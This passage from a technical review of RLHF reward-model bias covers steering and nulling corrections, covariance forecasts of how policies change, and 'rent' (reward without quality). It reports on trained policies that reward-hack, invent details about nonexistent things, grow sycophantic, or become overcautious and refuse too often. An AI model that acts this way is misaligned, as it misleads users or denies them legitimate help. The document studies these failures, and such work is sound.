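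Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. As with stated confidence, values above 1 reverse the preference rather than just remove it. At 1.25, the new head penalises movement along the chosen directions a quarter as strongly as the old one rewarded it, and at 2.50, one and a half times as strongly. Because HARVE adds this penalty for the targeted flaws, its gains overstate how much the original preference for them mattered. Raising α further eventually lowered accuracy.

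The directions were also computed from little data. Each flaw had 18 to 20 training pairs, and for some flaws the model had preferred the hacked response in only three. Selecting those pairs guarantees a direction that the reward head scores positively. When Liu and colleagues used all the training pairs instead, the average cosine with the reward head was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for the selected pairs. Still, the improvement on held-out pairs shows that the selected directions capture something general.

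They split each direction into a part shared with general style, which they estimated by contrasting long and short good responses, and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. But a linear head adds up contributions, and accuracy can behave this way without any interaction. Suppose a hacked answer gains 3 points of reward from style and 4 from the remainder, while the good answer leads by 2 on everything else. Removing either part alone leaves the hacked answer ahead, and removing both puts the good answer ahead.

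### What a curve along one direction can miss

HARVE's pairs for one legal flaw suggest that hedging has more than one dimension. The hacked response in each pair drops words such as "likely" and "generally" and presents its conclusions as certain, at almost the same length. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which lost the most accuracy to "I'm not entirely sure", preferred the properly hedged legal answer 71.4% of the time. Six of the eight reward models preferred it in most pairs, while GRM (21.4%) and FsfairX (40.0%) did not. Dropping a legal caveat can make an answer less accurate, so the preference may be for accuracy rather than for the hedge. Either way, the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't extend to every expression of uncertainty.

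Suppose admissions of doubt and qualified claims lie along two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, and the reward model's score has a slope of −1 along u₁ and +1 along u₂. A researcher who mixes both kinds of hedge in the contrast texts gets a direction halfway between them, along which the slope is zero. Steering along that direction produces a flat dose-response curve, even though each kind of hedge changes the score on its own.

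Nulling can reveal such a case. If a text edit moves the final hidden state by d, its effect on the score splits into two parts:

w·d = (w·p)(p·d) + w·d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of the movement perpendicular to p. Nulling p at full strength removes the first term, so repeating the text edit on the nulled model measures the second term. If most of the effect remains, the curve along p describes little of the bias. The edits should be new, because the second term averages zero by construction on the texts used to define p.

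A researcher who finds a large remainder can build separate directions from different kinds of hedge, make them perpendicular, and report a slope for each. The square root of the sum of the squared slopes is the steepest slope in the subspace they span. But each added direction can also carry information about quality, so removing more of them can lower accuracy. As Sun and colleagues increased the number of formatting features they removed from a Skywork model from 5 to 50, the gap between its accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs narrowed steadily, but overall accuracy peaked at 30 features.

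## Forecasting a trained policy from its reward model

How much training changes a policy's behaviour depends on both the reward model's scores and how often the policy already writes each kind of response.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt, RLHF tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. If a policy could give any probability to any response, the best one would be

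π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π in terms of π*:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence from π* reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

Suppose a closing summary raises a response's score by 0.5 points, β is 0.5, and responses with and without summaries are otherwise alike. The formula then multiplies the odds of writing a summary by exp(0.5 / 0.5), or 2.72:

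| Share of responses with a summary at the start | Odds at the start | Odds at the optimum | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.031 | 0.084 | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 97% | 32.3 | 87.9 | 98.9% |

The reward for including a summary is the same in all three rows, but the share of responses with a summary rises by 5, 23 and 2 percentage points. A developer therefore can't use the reward for a feature alone to predict how much a policy will change.

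Real training may also stop short of this optimum. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out that models have limited capacity and that optimisation is imperfect.

### Why covariance appears

When differences in reward are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Substituting this into the formula gives the approximate change in the average of any feature f:

change in f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

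The covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses to one prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the overall change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result along with an exact version that uses exp(r/β) in place of r. For a feature that is either present or absent, with a share p of responses containing it, the covariance is

Cov(f, r) = p(1 − p) · (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

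In the summary example, this approximation predicts that a 3% share rises by 2.9 points (the exact rise is 4.8) and a 50% share rises by 25 points (the exact rise is 23).

The gap in this formula is between responses that the policy actually writes, which may differ in much more than the feature. The earlier example grader gives 1 point for a correct answer regardless of hedging, and hedged answers average 0.36 points while unhedged ones average 0.60. If the policy hedges in 20% of its answers to a prompt and β is 0.5, the exact formula predicts that hedging will fall to 14.6%. Adding a hedge to an answer doesn't change its score, but hedging becomes rarer because correct answers, which are hedged less often, become more common. A forecast therefore has to include the confounding that makes correlations a poor test of what a reward model responds to.

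Covariance also determines how features change early in training. A small update that favours high-scoring responses changes a feature's average by about η · Cov(f, r), where η reflects the learning rate. In evolutionary biology, the same relation is called the Price equation and describes how selection changes the average of a trait. Both early in training and at the optimum, the feature's average changes by a coefficient κ times its within-prompt covariance with the reward. Early on, κ grows with the number of steps and doesn't depend on β, while at the optimum it is 1/β.

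The approximation can even get the direction of change wrong when rewards vary widely. Suppose every response that corrects a user's mistake scores 1, while responses that agree with it score 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the rest. Agreement averages only 0.25, so the covariance is negative and the approximation predicts less agreement. That is correct at β = 5, but at β = 1 agreement becomes more common, because the few responses that score 5 gain so much probability. Shapira and colleagues warn that such rare, high-scoring responses can reverse a forecast under strong optimisation.

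They used best-of-N sampling to test the direction of the effect, but not its size. For each question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average rewards. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The 128 responses per question came from a different model than the one used for best-of-N sampling, so the sign of the reward gap carried over to another policy.

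### Reward without quality

A developer also wants to know whether a higher score will come with better answers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, call the part of the reward that quality does not back rent, a term from economics for income that a firm gains without producing anything of value. They measure it as

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

The proxy is the reward model used in training. The gold reward is the average of two stronger reward models and stands in for true quality. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations of their scores on the same set of reference responses. If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, rent, the proxy reward minus the gold reward, rises by 0.8, or 40% of the proxy gain.

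The experiments paired small policies with proxies, each built on Qwen3 or Llama 3.2, in all four combinations. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent. The gold reward had levelled off by then but had hardly fallen.

Rent depends on how good the gold reward is. The gold reward came from two 8-billion-parameter models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, apparently the same two that penalised "I'm not entirely sure" in Fein and colleagues' tests. A policy that stopped hedging could therefore raise both rewards without adding rent. Two language models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of response pairs, which supports it as a general measure of quality but doesn't rule out a shared bias against hedging.

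Two further tests covered behaviours that are harder to delete from a text than formatting. One used questions about some 300 laws, studies, towns and other things that do not exist. Among the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored those with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above those that admitted uncertainty. Policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. The Llama proxy did not score invented details higher in the Qwen policy's answers, and the Qwen policy trained on it invented details in only 17% of cases.

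The fourth combination fits less well. On the starting Llama policy's answers, the Llama proxy also scored invented details 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, but training cut the frequency of invented details from 95% to 30%. The trained policy had largely stopped answering factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Comparing invented details with honest uncertainty would not show how highly the proxy scores this third kind of answer.

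In the other test, the user suggested a wrong answer. Responses that adopted it got about the same proxy reward as those that did not, although their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower. Training hardly changed how often the policies adopted the wrong answer, as the covariance formula would predict for a behaviour with almost no gap in proxy reward.

### Two forecasts for the same training run

These comparisons came after training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang and colleagues used the same testbed to make forecasts in advance. Their question was what happens when a developer replaces one reward model with another partway through training. Write Δr for the new model's score of a response minus the old model's score. The covariance forecast for feature f is

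change in f ≈ κ · average within-prompt Cov(f, Δr)

It needs only samples from the current policy, a way to count the feature, and both models' scores. The alternative uses counterfactual prices. If Δpⱼ is the change in the price of one unit of feature j, the forecast is

change in f ≈ κ · Σⱼ Cov(f, fⱼ) · Δpⱼ

The covariances between features are there because training that favours headers also favours whatever usually comes with headers.

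The two forecasts are equal if the change in reward, Δr, is a weighted sum of the features and the developer has measured every weight. Suppose headers and length each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The new reward model gives 0.4 more reward for each header and 0.3 more for each unit of length, but the developer has measured only the weight on headers. The weight-based forecast for length is then 0.5 × 0.4 × κ = 0.2κ. The covariance forecast is (0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) × κ = 0.5κ, because Δr includes the reward for length even though the developer hasn't measured it. The weight-based forecast can also be wrong when features interact, as headers and list markers do in this testbed.

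### Implanting known prices

To compare the forecasts, Wang and colleagues made reward models that differed in controlled ways. They chose four features that a rule can find and delete: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. They also tracked length, which cannot be deleted this way.

They retrained copies of the original reward model on its 3,000 preference pairs plus about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs consisted of a response and the same response with one feature deleted. The rest deleted a random sentence, to keep the value of content stable. Each pair had a soft label, meaning a target probability that the original version wins, instead of a fixed winner. If the old reward model scored the original Δ points above the edited version, the label was

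σ(Δ + δ)

where δ is the intended change in price. For a pair with Δ = 0.5, a δ of 0 gives a label of 62%, a δ of 4 gives 99%, and a δ of −4 gives 3%. One copy had δ = 0 for every feature. This placebo kept the old prices but went through the same retraining, so comparing the other copies with it removes the effects of retraining itself.

In the other eight copies, Wang and colleagues changed the rewards for several features at once. Two reward levels for each of four features give 16 possible combinations, and they used a balanced half of these (a fractional factorial design). Each feature has its higher reward level in four copies and its lower level in the other four, so all eight copies contribute to the estimate of every feature's effect.

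The implants changed the reward model less than intended. The intended change, a δ of 4 points, is 1.85 standard deviations of the original model's scores, but on the policies' own responses the measured effect of headers on the score changed by 0.45 to 0.87, and that of list markers by 0.20 to 0.49. The forecasts therefore used the measured scores and effects instead of the intended ones.

Wang and colleagues started with six policies built on Qwen3-1.7B, each already trained for 600 steps. They trained each policy for 50 more steps with the placebo, then branched it into nine runs of 200 steps, one for each reward model, for 54 runs in total. Just before the branching, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all nine reward models, and computed both forecasts. They fixed the analysis plan before the runs began.

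### What the forecasts got right

Two of the eight changes made responses so long that many hit the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded both changes from the main analysis. The table covers the other six. A direction counts as stable if the forecast has the same sign for all six starting policies. The share explained is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for a forecast that is no better than predicting no change.

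| | Covariance | Counterfactual prices |
|---|---|---|
| Stable directions correct, four deletable features | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Share explained, headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| Share explained, list markers | 91% | 66% |
| Share explained, length | 84% | 7% |
| Share explained, all three together | 82% | 50% |

The perfect scores for direction exclude length, for which the price forecast got the direction wrong in two of the six cases. In one, the new reward model gave less reward for headers, lists and summaries. Longer responses contain more of these, so the price forecast was that responses would get shorter by 0.47 standard deviations. Instead, they got longer by 1.28. The covariance forecast was a rise of 0.62, about half the actual increase.

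For headers, the text-edit forecast did better than the covariance forecast. When Wang and colleagues compared only the four deletable features and fitted a coefficient to each, the two forecasts explained similar shares, 75% and 81%, so most of the overall difference comes from length. Adding the reward effect of a random sentence to the analysis raised the share explained by the text-edit forecast from 50% to 73%. Text edits can therefore support a fairly good forecast if someone measures the effect of everything that matters, while covariance picks up such effects without a list. Including the two runaway cases widens the gap between the forecasts, to 83% against 15%.

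The 82% partly reflects fitting, because Wang and colleagues estimated κ for each feature from the same runs. A stricter test applied the same coefficients to new runs, which continued training from three of the starting policies. Each run used one of three better reward models, two built on Qwen and one on Llama, all trained on more preference data than the original. The covariance forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change. With newly fitted coefficients, it explained 77% and the price forecast explained 30%. Adding three more starting policies raised the share explained with the old coefficients to 74%. However, switching to the Llama model added about three times as many headers as forecast.

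The main runs used RLOO, a training algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO, another common algorithm, also divides by the spread of the rewards for that prompt, so Wang and colleagues divided the scores in the same way before computing the covariance. The forecast correctly predicted all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for the forecast from prices.

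### How far a policy moves

The fitted coefficients for headers, list markers and length were 47, 41 and 49. With β = 0.005, the first-order formula gives a coefficient of 1/β = 200 at the optimum, so in 200 steps the policies moved about a quarter as far as the formula predicts. With β this small, a feature worth half a standard deviation of reward would have its odds multiplied by e¹⁰⁰ at the optimum, and nearly every response would contain it. The optimum is therefore a poor guide to the size of the changes here, though the covariance still gives their direction.

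If training approaches the optimum smoothly, theory gives the coefficient after t steps as

κ(t) = (1 − e^(−ηβt)) / β

This is close to ηt early in training and to 1/β late in training. Wang and colleagues tested it by increasing the reward for headers and list markers at three values of β. Formatting initially changed at about the same rate at all three, as predicted. Late in training, the policies added about 7.4 formatting elements per response at β = 0.0025 and 3.9 at β = 0.01, a ratio of 1.9 rather than the predicted 4.

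The policies behaved as if the penalty's weight were about 0.0065 higher than β. In a later test, the estimate of this difference was 0.0029 after a price rise and zero after a price cut, so it describes some runs but is not yet a correction that a developer could apply.

### Forecasting rent

Replacing f with rent gives a forecast of whether a new reward model will lead to more reward without quality. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast's ranking of the six factorial changes by their effect on rent had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed rankings at the two times were also nearly opposite, so a developer who ran a 30-step trial would have picked the wrong reward model. Under GRPO, the forecast's correlation went from 0.89 to −0.83.

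The three real upgrades ranked as forecast. Rent fell under all of them, most under the Qwen model with the most training data and least under the Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reversals come from reducing the reward for a feature the policy already uses heavily, which none of the upgrades did for headers. After such reductions, the policies moved further from where they had started. The small size of the factorial forecasts may also have contributed. The largest for rent was 0.009, compared with 0.065 for the best Qwen model, so fairly small later effects could have reordered the factorial changes.

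A forecast also loses accuracy because the policy's responses change during training, which changes the covariance. In one set of runs, Wang and colleagues reduced the reward for formatting and recomputed the covariance after 400 steps. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005. They recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint, which takes little compute compared with training. The policy training runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training took under 100.

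The evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy and small reward models. The features tested were mostly formatting and did not include hedging or agreement. The covariance forecast requires only a way to detect a feature, so a language model could label hedged or sycophantic responses, but its labels would add errors that a rule for counting headers does not.

Hamidieh and colleagues take a different route that avoids the first-order approximation. Because the optimal policy depends on exp(r/β), adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If a new reward is a weighted sum of rewards for which trained policies already exist, the new policy's probabilities are proportional to

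π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^α₁ · (π₂/π₀)^α₂ · …

The weights α come from regressing the new scores on the old ones, after subtracting each prompt's average. A developer can read sample answers from the combined model before any new training. When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, the combined model recovered most of the gain that reinforcement learning would have produced. For other rewards, a coverage score indicates beforehand how well the existing policies can represent them. The method needs several already trained policies, whereas the covariance forecast needs one.

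### What a steering slope can forecast

When steering is applied just before a linear reward head, the slope of reward against steering strength equals the difference in average score between the two sets of texts used to build the direction. The choice of texts therefore determines which of the two forecasts the slope belongs to.

Responses paired with copies that lack the feature give its counterfactual price. The policy's own responses to one prompt, sorted by whether they contain the feature, give the gap in average reward from the covariance formula. Dividing that formula by p(1 − p), the variance of a feature that is either present or absent, gives

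w·v = Cov(f, r) / Var(f)

To forecast training, one has to multiply the slope by the variance again, separately for each prompt. Otherwise a prompt on which the policy almost never hedges counts as much as one on which it hedges half the time:

| Prompt | Share of hedged answers | Slope | Variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +0.6 | 0.25 | +0.150 |
| B | 2% | −2.0 | 0.0196 | −0.039 |
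| Average | 26% | −0.7 | | +0.055 |

Training should make hedging more common overall because the average covariance is positive, even though the average slope suggests a decrease. Hedging has little room to fall on prompt B.

One can build the weighting into the direction. Let u be the within-prompt covariance between the feature and each entry of the hidden state, averaged over prompts. Then

w·u = average within-prompt Cov(f, r)

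This also works for features that vary by degree, such as length. To compare two reward models, one computes w·u for each, converts both values to the scale that training will use, and subtracts one from the other.

These results follow algebraically for any linear head, provided that the hidden states are taken after the final normalisation and the direction keeps its original length. Scoring the same responses would give the same forecast.

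The slope is more useful for forecasting the effect of a correction. Nulling a direction p at strength α changes each response's score by −α(w·p)(p·h), so the forecast for any feature f is

change in f ≈ −κ · α · (w·p) · average within-prompt Cov(f, p·h)

Here w·p is the steering slope, and the covariance measures how the feature varies with position along the direction in the policy's own responses. If a reward model penalises hedging and the policy's longer answers tend to lie further along the hedging direction, nulling that direction would favour longer answers as well as hedged ones.

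At earlier layers, none of these equalities holds, and no theory connects the slope to the responses a trained policy will write. The slope might still be a useful predictor, but testing this would take an experiment. No published study appears to have compared steering slopes in a reward model with the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Nadaf's experiments examine finished reward models.

The nearest test measures activations but doesn't steer them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B to measure which groups of features were more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained the model on the pairs and compared its responses before and after. The differences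 between preferred and rejected responses explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. The figure was 58% for forecasts about particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method also showed that the data favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did then score lower on a safety test. But the method measures a difference between preferred and rejected responses without intervening on the activations, so the result includes everything that tends to accompany a feature and is closer to a covariance than to a steering slope.

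The factorial experiment would allow a direct test without new training runs. One could build directions for headers and list markers at several layers in each of the nine reward models, measure how their slopes differ from the placebo's, and compare those differences with the formatting changes that Wang and colleagues recorded. Steering at an earlier layer would be worth doing if it predicted those changes better than the covariance computed from the scores does.

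## Policies trained on biased and corrected rewards

Before training a policy on a corrected reward model, a developer can test the correction with best-of-N sampling. Fein and colleagues tested length nulling this way on 64 answers to each prompt from a small language model. On 512 general prompts, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.08 to 0.01, and the rate at which the reward models picked a correct answer rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

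Lamparth and colleagues list the results for each reward model. In the table, the win rate is how often the answer picked with the correction beat the answer picked without it, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Length correlation, general prompts | Win rate, general prompts | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |
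| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |

The gain in accuracy comes almost entirely from DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five reward models. AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favoured short answers before the correction. The correction removed most of that preference, but the selected answers got worse. The model's length direction may also carry information about quality. For the general prompts, Fein and colleagues built new directions from 293 other general prompts instead of reusing the directions from mathematics, so a developer may have to rebuild the direction for each kind of prompt.

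The published calibration method that did harm in the same tests fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all prompts, then subtracts that curve from the rewards. On the general prompts, it changed Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's within-prompt correlation from 0.09 to −0.23. On mathematics, it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.03 to 0.15 and lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The earlier example with two prompts shows how this can happen. The 400-word answer about how a bill becomes law scored 2 points below the 200-word one. A straight line fitted to all six answers rises by 0.0136 points per word, so subtracting it lowers the longer answer by a further 2.7 points relative to the shorter one. This removes the correlation between length and score across the six answers, but increases the longer answer's penalty from 2 points to 4.7. On mathematics, the error probably goes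 the other way because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downwards.

Corrections along a linear direction date back to at least 2024, when Papadatos and Freedman proposed penalizing sycophancy with a linear probe. Lamparth and colleagues group that method with nulling because both remove whatever accompanies the bias in the data used to find the direction, even if it isn't part of the bias.

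Selection is only a rough substitute for training. Always picking the highest-scoring response resembles training with almost no KL penalty, and 64 samples may include nothing like the responses a trained policy would write. Choosing each sample with probability proportional to exp(r/β) is a closer substitute, and Lamparth and colleagues note that it approaches the optimal policy as the number of samples grows.

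### How much of a preference reaches the policy

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured the same preference in a reward model and in the policy trained on it. They wanted to detect whether a company trains on documents its users upload. They put a marker in 1% of the documents and simulated user feedback that slightly favoured answers containing a chosen string, such as "ZXYPRKLMQST", when the marker was present. They then trained a reward model on this feedback and used that model to train a policy.

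| | Questions about documents | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the string's reward when the marker is present | 0.48 points | 0.53 points |
| Increase in the string's log-probability in the trained policy | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Policy figure divided by reward figure | 17% | 23% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy reflects 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias and describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel. The percentages are hard to interpret because each is a change in log-probability divided by a number of reward points. Doubling both β and every reward would train the same policy but halve the percentage, so nobody can apply these figures to another reward model.

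If including the string earned 0.48 points more than leaving it out, the optimal policy at β = 0.04, the value used with one of the two training algorithms, would raise the string's log-odds by 0.48 / 0.04 = 12. When training stopped, the log-odds had risen by only 0.08, which makes the string about 8% more likely and is less than 1% of the increase under the optimal policy.

The reward figure also has a weakness, because it compares the same answer's score on two prompts, one with the marker and one without. If the reward model scored every answer to a marked document higher, the figure would rise but training would not change. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by keeping the average feedback for marked and unmarked documents similar. It would be safer to measure how much including the string raises the score, and compare that increase between marked and unmarked documents.

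Some of the loss may come from the test prompts, which, unlike the training prompts, did not tell the policy to write the string if the marker was present. A policy also has to write something before training can reward it, and Chen and colleagues found that very rare symbols gave the policy too little chance to learn. This agrees with the covariance formula, in which a feature the policy never uses has no effect.

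The effect also varied between policies. For each task, Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with the documents and 50 without them. They set a threshold so that about 10% of the policies trained without the documents exceeded it. Of the policies trained with the documents, 67% exceeded it on questions and 60% on summaries. When only 0.1% of the documents contained markers, the effect on the policy was close to zero. A weak effect in one trained policy is therefore poor evidence that the reward model has no preference.

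### A length penalty that changed more than length

BiasReducer's correction limited how much a policy's answers lengthened during training, as intended. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether correcting one bias also affects other behaviour. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, and each policy trained for 600 steps.

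| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

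TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy about the same, so the penalty caused the changes. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide at λ = 8 (0.29 to 0.52), but it lies below the interval for λ = 0 (0.53 to 0.58).

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution because the correction reduces one bias, but optimisation then pushes the policy towards another feature that the reward model favours. They suggest that a policy under pressure to be brief drops hedges first because hedges use up tokens and reward models already penalise them.

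The results support part of this account. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. This gap grows by 0.19 mostly because accuracy falls by 0.15, while confidence rises by only 0.04.

The experiment didn't measure hedging or test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the shift. The penalty may have harmed free-form answers in some other way, and MMLU would probably not reveal this because the policy only has to give a letter. Lamparth and colleagues propose checking whether the reward model scores more confident answers higher when the prompt and length are held fixed. The results come from a single reward model and a single starting policy.

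In an earlier study, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other language models with a similar penalty. The quality of the answers still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too often. The researchers showed these refusals only through examples and did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty.

### Shorter answers that side with the user

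A length penalty could also encourage agreement if agreeable answers tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this pattern in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the author to be at fault. Responses that an LLM judge classified as endorsing the author's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

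At about four characters per token, that is a difference of 31 tokens. The stronger penalty in the training experiment would then favor the endorsing response by about 2.5 points. Yet the trained policies showed no significant change in how often they gave in to an objecting user. That test measures a different kind of sycophancy, and the starting policy already gave in on 65% of the questions it had answered correctly.

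The pattern depends on the measure. When the researchers asked the models separately for a verdict on who was at fault, the link between siding with the post's author and response length was not statistically significant. The data contain only one response per model and post, so they can't show the within-prompt covariance that matters for training.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern: training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also increased the other. A developer who wants to know how a length penalty will affect agreement therefore has to check the policy that will be trained.

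### Why a fixed set of texts can't show that a bias is gone

A developer might correct a reward model for length and then test it again on the same benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can reliably show whether the correction will remove the bias from a trained policy, replace it with another or make the answers worse. This is true even if the developer knows the real quality of every text.

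The proof uses a simple case with three features: length L, stated confidence C and quality Q. Only Q matters to the user. The reward before and after the correction is

r = L + C + Q  and  r′ = C + Q

The argument has three steps:

1. On the benchmark, the three features vary independently. Every statistic that the developer can compute, such as accuracy or the correlation between length and reward, depends only on the benchmark texts and the two reward functions.
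2. In the starting policy's responses, the features may be correlated. If they are normally distributed, removing L from the reward changes the optimal policy's average of any feature f by exactly −Cov(f, L) / β.
3. The developer can therefore switch to a different starting policy without changing any benchmark result, and the same correction can have a different outcome.

The next table gives four starting policies, with β = 1 and every feature scaled to a variance of 1. The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence. In the table, the correlation is zero or negative, in line with the training experiment, where shorter responses came with higher confidence.

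| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The definition of substitution is broad because it counts a change in either direction. It includes changes a developer might welcome, such as the fall in confidence in the published version of the third case.

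The theorem shows that benchmark results can't always settle the question, but they can still be useful evidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the performance of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with that of PPO.

An exception is when the test set consists of the starting policy's own responses and the developer knows β. Weighting each response by exp(r/β) then estimates what the optimal policy will do. Both this estimate and the covariance forecast rely on samples from the starting policy, so they become unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

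### What evidence is enough

A developer can tell the four outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their responses on true quality and every other spurious feature on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is sufficient, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The hard part is measuring quality and making the list, since an unlisted feature can change unnoticed.

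They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting policies from different model families. Best-of-N sampling or a short training run can substitute for full training. However, early results from a short run can reverse later in training, as the rankings by rent did.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the comparison with weaker corrections that remove only a fraction c of the feature's contribution to the score. Plotting the quality of the policy's answers against c gives a dose-response curve for the correction. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information. In the last row of the table, any correction lowers quality by 0.5c, so the best choice is to leave the length preference alone.

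Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish success by this standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These include the nulling method of Fein and colleagues, because AllenAI-Llama-8B had a win rate of 46.2%. Another twelve showed that the trained or selected responses improved but did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of a policy's responses. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

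### Steering curves and text edits after a correction

Steering curves and measurements of how counterfactual text edits change the reward also usually come from fixed texts, so the theorem's argument applies to them. After full nulling at a linear reward head, moving the hidden state only along the nulled direction leaves the reward unchanged by construction, whether the movement comes from steering or from a text edit. These results don't depend on the policy that the developer is about to train.

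Suppose a reward model takes 0.8 points off every hedged answer and treats all other answers alike. A policy hedges in 20% of its answers. Its hedged answers are correct 36% of the time, and its unhedged answers 60%. Training on this reward with β = 1 cuts hedging to 10% and raises accuracy from 55.2% to 57.6%. If the developer first removes the penalty, hedging stays at 20% and accuracy at 55.2%. For another policy whose hedged and unhedged answers are equally accurate, the correction would preserve hedging without lowering accuracy, even though the reward model's steering curve and hedging penalty are the same.

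Steering can still reveal one possible cause of substitution, which is overlap between directions inside the reward model. If p is the nulled direction, scaled to length 1, then the slope along another direction v becomes

w′·v = w·v − (w·p)(p·v)

If the reward rises by 0.5 points per unit along the length direction, and the length and confidence directions are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.3, nulling length raises the slope for confidence by 0.15. A developer can compute this change for dozens of directions without generating any text and add those with large changes to the list of features to watch. However, the calculation doesn't account for how often the policy combines the features in its responses.

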